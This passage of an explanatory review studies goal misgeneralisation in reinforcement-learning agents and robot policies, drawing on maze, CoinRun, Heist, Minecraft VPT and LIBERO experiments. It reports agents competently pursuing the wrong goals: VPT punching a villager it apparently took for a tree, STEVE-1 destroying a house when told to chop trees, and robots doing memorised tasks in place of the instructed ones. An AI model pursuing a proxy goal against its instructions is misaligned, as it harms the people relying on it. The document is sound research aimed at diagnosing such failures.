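Moving the real cheese to a square attracted the mouse more strongly than editing all 11 channels did. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking the cheese, just as the CoinRun agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The mouse uses the 11 channels, but the experiment does not show that it needs them.

### Taking the cheese away

Another of Mini and colleagues' edits comes closer to removing target detection. They ran the network on the same maze with the cheese and without it, with the mouse at the start both times, and recorded the activations (A with cheese, B without). They then subtracted the difference, A − B, from the activations at every later step. The result must match a maze without cheese when the mouse is at the starting square, since A − (A − B) = B, but it may not match elsewhere because the activations also depend on where the mouse is.

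In 100 mazes, the subtraction made the mouse much less likely to take the turning towards the cheese. In many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were hidden, and headed for the top right instead. Subtracting the same difference also worked in other mazes, provided the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so the difference depended more on the cheese's position than on the walls.

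This result is evidence against the view that targets and skills use all the same features. If the mouse had needed its cheese features to navigate corridors, it should have become lost without them. Instead, it could fall back on its preference for the corner. This fallback gave the experiment a control that many of the coloured-line tests lacked. A mouse trained to reach randomly placed cheese might have wandered after the same edit, even if its movement skill had been just as separate.

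Mini and colleagues also made the mouse more likely to head for the top right corner. They altered a maze so that its open squares extended further into the top right, took the difference in activations between the altered maze and the original, and added this difference to the network's activations. Adding it while subtracting the cheese difference produced both effects. The two attractions can therefore change independently, at least in some mazes.

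The edits worked in only one direction, however. Adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse more interested in cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it less interested in the corner. If each difference controlled how strongly the mouse pursued one goal, both directions should have worked. Subtracting the cheese difference probably stops the network from detecting cheese at a particular place, which changes where the mouse goes but not how much it would prefer cheese it could detect.

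These experiments also don't test the reverse case, in which a mouse can no longer navigate but still selects the cheese. Testing it would require removing the features for walls and then finding a sign of the mouse's choice other than where it walks. For example, researchers could check whether the cheese-tracking channels still changed its first move in an open area. All the edits also came halfway through the network, so they don't show whether a change of colour in the image would disrupt the signals for both the cheese and the walls before that point.

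### Several targets in the same channels

A later analysis of an agent trained on the Procgen game Heist found that it did not use a separate feature for each target. In Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and then reaches a gem. The agent's network had five convolutional layers and was trained for about 800 million steps.

They placed the agent in a T-shaped maze and changed only the object at the end. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different strengths. As the agent moved through the maze, the responses to different objects rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth. The network seemed to encode an object's identity in how strongly these shared channels responded.

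One experiment tested whether changing every activation by the same amount would change the agent's target. It used a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Without any change, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer made it take the green key first in 94%, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. More trials ended with no object collected as the changes became extreme, but the agent could still navigate over much of the range.

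The activations probably reflect how much of the task remains. Early in a level, places the agent still has to visit have strongly negative activations. In one channel, the average was −12.6 at the start and rose to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the level, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This does not explain why lower values lead the agent to the red key, and the researchers were unsure why.

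They also set the activations to zero in three of the four arms. The agent then always went to the remaining arm, although nothing blocked the others. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the altered arms whatever was in them. Changing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. This part of the network seems to represent which regions are worth entering, regardless of which objects they contain.

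Such a signal is hard to assign to either target choice or movement, because it determines which object the agent reaches by determining which corridor the agent enters. A visual change that disrupted it might make the agent choose the wrong key, or ignore the right corridor while still detecting the key. In Heist, then, targets clearly share features with one another, and choosing a target is harder to separate from finding a route to it than it is in the cheese maze.

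Linear probes gave slightly different results. They could usually identify the agent's current target from the middle layers, and they predicted its direction of movement best from layers near the end of the network.

| Layer | Current target | Direction of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3 | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4 | 97.6% | 51.7% |
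| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The researchers interpreted this as two stages, in which the network first identifies its target and then computes how to move. That fits the mixed account, but the evidence comes only from decoding, and a probe can miss information that is in a form it cannot read. In the last row, the probe performed at chance on direction. The layer must still contain information about direction, because the network computes its moves through this layer and the agent almost always completed its levels.

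The edits are stronger evidence, with some reservations. Many single-channel edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, so they may have exploited connections that the agent rarely uses. Setting activations to zero is more convincing because it stays within the normal range. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one small network. To check whether the sharing came from having too few channels, the researchers trained a second kind of network to re-express the activations with four times as many features. These features still responded to several objects, so a shortage of channels probably doesn't explain the sharing.

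### New goals from a few weights

For the Craftax agent, copying weights from an agent with a different goal worked better than editing activations along the probe directions. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* further trained copies of the original agent, each on a single objective such as killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new objective as the retrained copy.

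This shows that a small change can redirect skills the agent already has, which is easier to explain if skills are not rebuilt for each goal. But the transplanted weights need not have represented a goal before the extra training. They might only strengthen existing reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow. The write-up favours this reading and suggests that the agent has sets of weights tied to particular goals, with no general mechanism that could be directed towards any goal. If so, its goals and skills overlap considerably, because strengthening the "attack cow" reflex changes both what the agent pursues and how it behaves near cows.

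### What the critic predicts and where the actor goes

Comparing the actor and critic is another way to see whether one set of features can serve different purposes. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the two share a convolutional network but each has its own layers on top, so they can use the same features differently.

The researchers tested what the critic had learned in CoinRun by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In maps of the pixels that most affected the critic, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

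They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the actor had been steering toward high estimates, the agent should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned "move to the wall" and the actor had learned "move right", so neither had learned to go to the coin.

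The two parts need not have disagreed during training. Just before the end wall, the critic correctly predicted nearly all of the reward and the actor correctly kept going, because the coin was next to the wall and touching the coin ended the level. The agent had never been beyond the wall, so training had not determined what either part should do there.

This critic ignored the coin, whereas the critic in the 2020 analysis appeared to use it. The two networks had different designs and training, which may explain the difference. A simpler possible explanation is that coins and end walls always appeared together, so training fixed only their combined effect on the estimate. If the end of the level should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, a critic could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, or 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall. These critics would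 be equally accurate in training, but their estimates would differ if the coin were moved away from the wall.

The wall experiment is good evidence that shared features can support different behaviour in different parts of a network. It cannot settle whether goals and skills are separate, because at test time the actor alone controls both the agent's movement to the right and its jumps over the lava.

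### Training the actor and critic apart

The critic can still affect what the actor learns in a shared network, because both shape the same features. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares shared networks with separate actor and critic networks, using PPO and two related algorithms on the Procgen games.

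In one example they give, the actor and the critic need quite different information. An agent inspects items on an assembly line and must accept the good ones and reject the defective ones. The ideal actor only has to know whether the current item is defective. The ideal critic has to know how many items remain, because that determines how much reward is still available. Two situations can therefore call for the same action but have very different values, or have equal value but call for opposite actions. Similarly, in a maze, "turn left" may be the correct move both 5 steps and 50 steps from the cheese.

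Garcin and colleagues used mutual information to measure what each network's features contained. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With eight equally likely levels, the mutual information between the features and the level is 3 bits if the features identify the level exactly, and zero if they look the same in every level. The table shows the change in mutual information relative to a shared PPO network.

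| What the features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward is still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one image to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two images are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The separate actor kept more information about actions and less about the particular level. The critic did the opposite, which makes sense because a level's length and difficulty affect how much reward the agent can expect. In a shared network, training the critic therefore encourages features that identify individual levels, and the actor may come to depend on them. Song and colleagues' Sonic agents relied on clouds and the scoreboard, the kind of detail that helps a critic track progress but that an actor would do better to ignore.

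Separate networks also performed better in Garcin and colleagues' tests. A separate design did better than a shared one with four times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage.

The increase in the actor's information about future reward is surprising, since nothing trained the separate actor to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues traced it to the data. The critic's estimates determine which moves PPO reinforces, so they influence which situations the agent visits. With a separate critic, the agent visited situations whose images contained more information about future reward, and the actor extracted about the same fraction of it as before. The actor therefore still depends on the critic after the network is split.

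### What separation can protect

The link with robustness comes from a theorem about new levels. Let L be the set of training levels, |L| their number, and Z_A the actor's features. If the value of every situation lies between −D/2 and D/2, then

average score on training levels − average score on all levels ≤ √[(2D² / |L|) × I(Z_A; L)]

where I(Z_A; L) is the mutual information between the features and the level. For rewards of up to 10, D is 20. With 200 training levels and a mutual information of 3 (in natural-logarithm units), the limit on the gap is √12, or about 3.5. Reducing the information by 20%, as separation did on average, lowers the limit to about 3.1. Training on more levels lowers it too.

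This is an upper limit, so the actual gap may be much smaller. It also compares training levels only with others from the same generator, so it does not cover a new colour scheme or a coin in a new place. An actor's features could contain no information about which level it is in, so that it generalises perfectly to new levels of the usual kind, but still depend on a shade of yellow that disappears when the palette changes.

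The same is true of goals. An actor that learned to move right in CoinRun would score very well on this measure, because that rule requires no information about which level the agent is in. A separate network may make the actor less dependent on scenery, and so protect some of its skills, but it adds no incentive to pursue the coin.

Mutual information also measures only what the features contain. The actor may not use some of the remaining information about levels, or may depend heavily on a small part of it. To test which features the actor uses, researchers could train shared and separate networks on the same CoinRun levels, then remove the coin, wall and buzzsaw features from each in turn. They would need to count missed coins and deaths separately, in both ordinary and recoloured levels. If separation protects only skills, agents with separate networks should die less often in recoloured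 levels than agents with shared networks, but miss moved coins just as often.

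## Minecraft agents and robot policies

The maze and platform-game agents are small networks that process simple graphics. Larger agents train on far more varied images, so they might learn more reliable features. Tests of a Minecraft agent and of robot arms suggest that size alone does not prevent changed goals or lost skills.

### A villager under the leaves

VPT (Video PreTraining) is an agent that OpenAI built to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a world of blocks. It has 250 million parameters, receives the same first-person view as a human player, and acts by pressing keys and moving a mouse. It first learned to imitate people from 70,000 hours of video. OpenAI then used rewards to train it for over 230,000 in-game hours to make a diamond pickaxe. It starts each game by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs. It makes an iron pickaxe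 in about 80% of games and a diamond one in 2%.

Because image networks often recognise objects by irrelevant features, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, looked for something that VPT might mistake for a tree. In ordinary villages, VPT sometimes attacked villagers who were standing under leaves, but it stopped attacking once they ran away. The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager in brown clothes and fenced the villager in with four invisible blocks. VPT attacked this "villager-tree" most of the time. In roughly 30% of episodes it killed the villager, which takes about 20 punches.

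VPT samples its actions from the probabilities it computes, so the same scene can turn out differently each time. In roughly 100 runs with one villager-tree on the left and another on the right, it went to each about half the time. In several runs it ran past both to trees farther away, and once it turned around and went the other way.

Some evidence suggests that VPT treated the villager as a tree trunk. VPT normally opens its inventory, the screen that lists what it has collected, after attacking a tree. In one episode it did the same after attacking the villager, although the inventory was empty. Saliency maps showed that from a distance it responds more to a tree's foliage than to its trunk. When the researchers combined the responses of many filters in the fifth convolutional layer into a single colour picture, they saw no clear boundary between the villager and the tree.

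However, the compression may have hidden a difference. In a preliminary test, Jucys and colleagues blocked every attack to which VPT gave a probability below 99%. VPT then did not attack the villager, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but got stuck trying to dig through grass. VPT often gives a probability above 99.99% to attacking a real tree directly in front of it, so it probably gave a lower probability to attacking the villager. If so, some part of the network distinguishes the two, though not well enough to prevent the attack.

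The researchers also edited activations, as Mini and colleagues did with the mouse. They took the difference between VPT's activations in front of a tree and in an empty field, then added three times that difference while VPT played. VPT kept punching the air. When they subtracted the same amount, VPT did not punch a tree right in front of it. The tree signal therefore helps cause the attack, but adding it also made VPT lose some abilities, so the edit affected more than target detection.

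### Wrong goal or mistaken identity

Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, but they also say VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk. Both descriptions can be right, because the definitions of goal misgeneralisation concern behaviour. VPT walked up to the villager, aimed and kept punching, so it competently pursued something that yields no wood. It could also have achieved the intended goal, since it reliably chops real trees and there were real logs just above the villager. In one recorded episode, it attacked the villager for a few seconds, then looked up and chopped those logs.

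VPT's behavioural objective is probably closer to "attack the upright brown thing under the leaves" than to "kill villagers", because it stopped targeting villagers that ran away. Of the three jobs, only target detection seems to have gone wrong. VPT still chose what looked like the nearest trunk and could reach and hit it.

The mouse that goes to the yellow gem may also have mistaken one object for another, but researchers cannot tell from its path alone. To distinguish a wrong goal from mistaken identity, they need evidence that the agent can tell the two objects apart. For VPT, they could place a villager and a real trunk at equal distances under identical leaves. If VPT nearly always went to the trunk, it could evidently tell them apart, and its attacks on a lone villager would look more like a second choice than a mistake. If it went to each half the time, mistaken identity would be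 the better explanation.

The villager case is probably best described as goal misgeneralisation caused by a detection error. Punching a villager wastes time and yields no wood, so the existing reward already favours trunks, and more training in similar scenes might be enough to correct the error.

### One hundred and forty versions of the same agent

Jucys and colleagues studied only one trained copy of VPT, and compared themselves to a biology lab with a single rat. They also briefly tried STEVE-1, a version of VPT that follows short written instructions. When they told it to chop trees near a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying the house.

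STEVE-1 learned to follow instructions by imitating recorded play. Hindsight relabelling treats the outcome of each stretch of play as its goal, and the agent learns to copy the actions that led there. *STEVE-1* (2023) reports that this training added only about 1% to the computing already used for VPT, and attributes most of the agent's abilities to VPT's original training.

*MultiSTEVE-1s*, released in 2026, repeats this procedure many times. It provides 140 fine-tuned versions of VPT and over 1,000 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The researchers kept the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) fixed and varied only the randomness of training. Runs in one group differed in their starting weights and in the order or choice of data, while runs in another differed only in the least significant bit of one starting weight. If the network stores weights in the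 usual 32-bit format, flipping that bit changes the weight by roughly one part in ten million.

The agents in the second group behaved almost as differently from each other as those in the first, probably because small differences grow during training. The altered weight slightly changes the network's output, which changes the next update to many other weights, and this repeats over thousands of updates. Rounding differences between computers can be about as small as the change to that weight, so even two runs with the same random seed might produce different agents.

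The agents were about equally capable at familiar tasks but differed in how they treated villagers. In one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found similar differences between seeds in their small maze agents. But the Minecraft agents all inherited their main skills from the same VPT model, so a brief final stage of training was enough to make them differ.

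Kill rates can exaggerate differences in what the agents detect or pursue. A villager dies only after about 20 punches, so an agent that usually stops at 15 would have a low kill rate even if it attacked every villager. The original VPT went for the villager-tree much more often than it killed the villager. To find out whether the 5% agent recognises villagers, researchers would have to measure how often it approaches them and how long it attacks.

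The release also examines attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier frames it draws on. Several heads already identified in VPT kept their roles after fine-tuning, but they attended to the same important frame with considerably different strength across agents and checkpoints. It is still unknown whether this variation causes the differences in villager killing.

### When a robot misses

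Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the butter and place it in the basket", into arm movements. Most learn by imitating demonstrations. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, where many succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only in barely visible changes to where objects start, so a robot can score well by repeating what it has memorised.

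*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time and tested ten models. The table shows the success rates of four. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are widely used, and RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further with rewards.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| Background texture | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 90.4% |
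| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 87.9% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Position or angle of the main camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 58.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 36.7% |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 80.1% |

New textures did less harm here than new backgrounds did to Cherepanov and colleagues' agents. Some models cope well with unfamiliar lighting partly because a second camera, on the robot's wrist, sees objects from close up. With the main camera blacked out, three of these models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. The success rate of OpenVLA, an earlier model with only the main camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% when the lighting changed.

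Moving the camera reduces performance more because it changes where everything appears in the image. A robot may have learned that an object in the middle of the image is 30 centimetres ahead. If the camera is moved to the left, the same object appears right of the middle, and the arm reaches too far to the right even if the network still recognises the object.

Many of the failures that Fei and colleagues recorded were cases of fumbling. After a camera shift, the arm misjudged where the target was. After a change in its starting pose, it drifted off course. In another case, it failed to turn far enough and hit an object that the researchers had added. A further case is harder to classify because the robot mistook a nearby object for the plate it was supposed to use.

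Training on more varied demonstrations restored some of these skills. The researchers trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations that varied the camera position, lighting, textures, noise, added objects and wording of instructions. On their final set of tests, success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a new starting pose, which the extra demonstrations did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Changing how the model represents movements can also help with new poses. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) represents movements relative to a coordinate frame selected from the model's visual input, and reports success rates of 66.0% with new starting poses and 69.7% with moved cameras.

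### When it does the wrong task well

Other robots fail by skilfully doing the wrong task. Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the recorded cases the robot carried out the task it had learned for that scene. In one case, they asked for the butter and the robot neatly put the alphabet soup in the basket. Picking up butter was also one of its original training tasks, though perhaps with the butter in a different place.

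OpenVLA-OFT also did about as well on one group of tasks when the researchers left the instruction blank. Its high score with reworded instructions is therefore poor evidence that it understands them, because a robot that ignores instructions would not be affected by new wording. The same caution applies to *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), in which the success rate of a newer model, GR00T-N1.7, stayed at about 62% across three levels of paraphrasing but fell from 63% to 29% as camera shifts grew larger.

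Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found the same failure in policies trained on many robot datasets at once. They told three policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of these datasets. All three instead went to pick up a can of Coke, a task that appeared only in another dataset.

These cases resemble the mouse that walks competently to the wrong object. They are goal misgeneralisation by Shah and colleagues' definition if the robot could have done what it was told. It probably could have for tasks nearly identical to those it was trained on, but this is less certain when the requested object is somewhere new.

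Zhou and colleagues found cases between a changed goal and a lost skill. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle had usually been. When they moved the target, the arm still went to the old place. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the target was moved more than 0.2 units on the simulator's scale, and the stronger π0.5 never succeeded beyond about 0.4.

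An arm that reaches for the old place might be pursuing a location, like the mouse that goes to the corner, or it might only be replaying a movement. Changing its starting pose would help to distinguish these. If it still reached the old place, "go to that place" would describe its behaviour well. If it repeated the same joint movements and ended up somewhere else, it would be more like the gridworld policy that memorised a single route. The large drops in performance from new starting poses suggest that many of these models have memorised movements at least in part.

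### How an instruction helps the diagnosis

The maze agents did not take instructions, so researchers had to infer their goals from where they went. With a robot, researchers can change the instruction while keeping the starting scene identical, down to the pixel. If the robot behaves as before, its choice of target does not depend on the instruction. Researchers can also give the original instruction in the same scene, which is like putting the yellow line back in the maze. If the robot succeeds, it can evidently still see and move in that scene.

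| What researchers change | What the robot does | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction | Completes the usual task for that scene | It chooses its target by the scene |
| Only the instruction | Reaches for the new object and drops it | It lacks the movement skill |
| Only the camera or lighting | Reaches for the requested object and misses | It misjudges the object's position |
| Only the requested object's position | Reaches for the old place | It relies on a remembered place or movement |

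The results are often mixed. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) records where robots try to grasp. Their grasps cluster around the object from the training task when they are given the familiar instruction or none. When they are given a new instruction for the same scene, some grasps shift to the requested object while others stay near the training object.

A robot can also respond to an instruction without looking for the object it names. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes robots that do the task associated with the scene from robots that use the instruction to pick a memorised movement. In a familiar scene, a robot of the second kind will seem to understand a changed instruction, because its arm goes to the right object. Moving the object shows whether the robot is locating it or repeating a memorised movement.

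One weakness of that test is that a moved object may also require a movement the robot never practised. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids this by rearranging objects so that every movement remains familiar, and by scoring which object the arm heads for. In training, the word "red" had coincided with a downward movement. When the researchers put the red object at the top, the arm could still move down in response to the word. The robot was able to move both up and down, so the failure was not due to a lack of movement skill.

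### Why training lets robots ignore instructions

If the scene almost always reveals the task, a robot loses very little by ignoring the instruction. *APT* (2026) makes this precise. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated action, and let H measure uncertainty. Then

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the instruction helps to predict the action once the image is known. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. Suppose each scene goes with one instruction in 99% of demonstrations and with another in 1%. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, so the best policy that ignores language is at most that much worse at predicting actions. This bound doesn't prove that training will find such a policy, but the paper argues that it tends to, because a policy that uses only the image is simpler.

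Xing and colleagues explain how combining datasets can create the problem. Suppose two equally large datasets share no tasks and no camera viewpoints, and that within each dataset, task and viewpoint are independent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between viewpoint and task in the combined data is

link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of viewpoints within the two datasets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task exactly. With two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints in each, C is 4 and the link falls to 0.5. The viewpoint still shows which dataset a demonstration came from, but no longer which of its two tasks the robot should do.

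They tested this on a real robot arm by fine-tuning π0 on one task filmed from one viewpoint and another filmed from a second, then swapping the viewpoints. The robot tended to do the task paired with the viewpoint in training and succeeded at the requested one only 20% of the time. When they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the robot stopped doing the wrong task. The same viewpoint could now go with two different tasks, so the robot had to use the instruction. The added demonstrations had much the same effect as the few moved coins in CoinRun.

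Generating artificial images of each task from the other viewpoint also helped, raising success to 55%. But more variety does not always help. In a simulated version, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success with new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero because every viewpoint still revealed the task.

Making a robot's vision more robust may not change how it uses instructions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports a method that greatly reduces failures after visual changes, but failures with instructions and starting poses remain.

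### Imitation and reward

Comparing these robots with the maze agents requires care. The robots that learned only by imitation had no training reward, so the instruction has to stand in for the intended goal. Imitation training also scores each movement, while the reward in a maze depends on reaching the target. Two equally short paths to the cheese earn a mouse the same reward, but training penalises an imitating robot for departing from the demonstration even if it puts the right object in the basket. This may encourage robots to replay demonstrated movements. Their training also covers mainly situations that the demonstrators reached, so they get little practice at recovering from their own errors, whereas a mouse learning by reward regularly makes and corrects errors.

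RIPT-VLA starts as OpenVLA-OFT, then practises the tasks and is rewarded for completing them. After each of Fei and colleagues' changes, its success rate was within three percentage points of OpenVLA-OFT's. The added reward training evidently did not make it robust, but this is limited evidence about agents that learn by reward from the start, because RIPT-VLA learned by imitation first.

VPT's training also combined two methods, imitation of people followed by reward. Some players attack villagers, so VPT could have copied this from the videos, although that would not explain why it stopped pursuing villagers that moved. The agents in *MultiSTEVE-1s* then had another stage of imitation, so the differences in how often they kill villagers do not show how much agents trained only by reward would differ. For a cleaner comparison, researchers could train the same network on the same scenes,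 once by imitation and once by reward, and then change the instruction and the scene separately.
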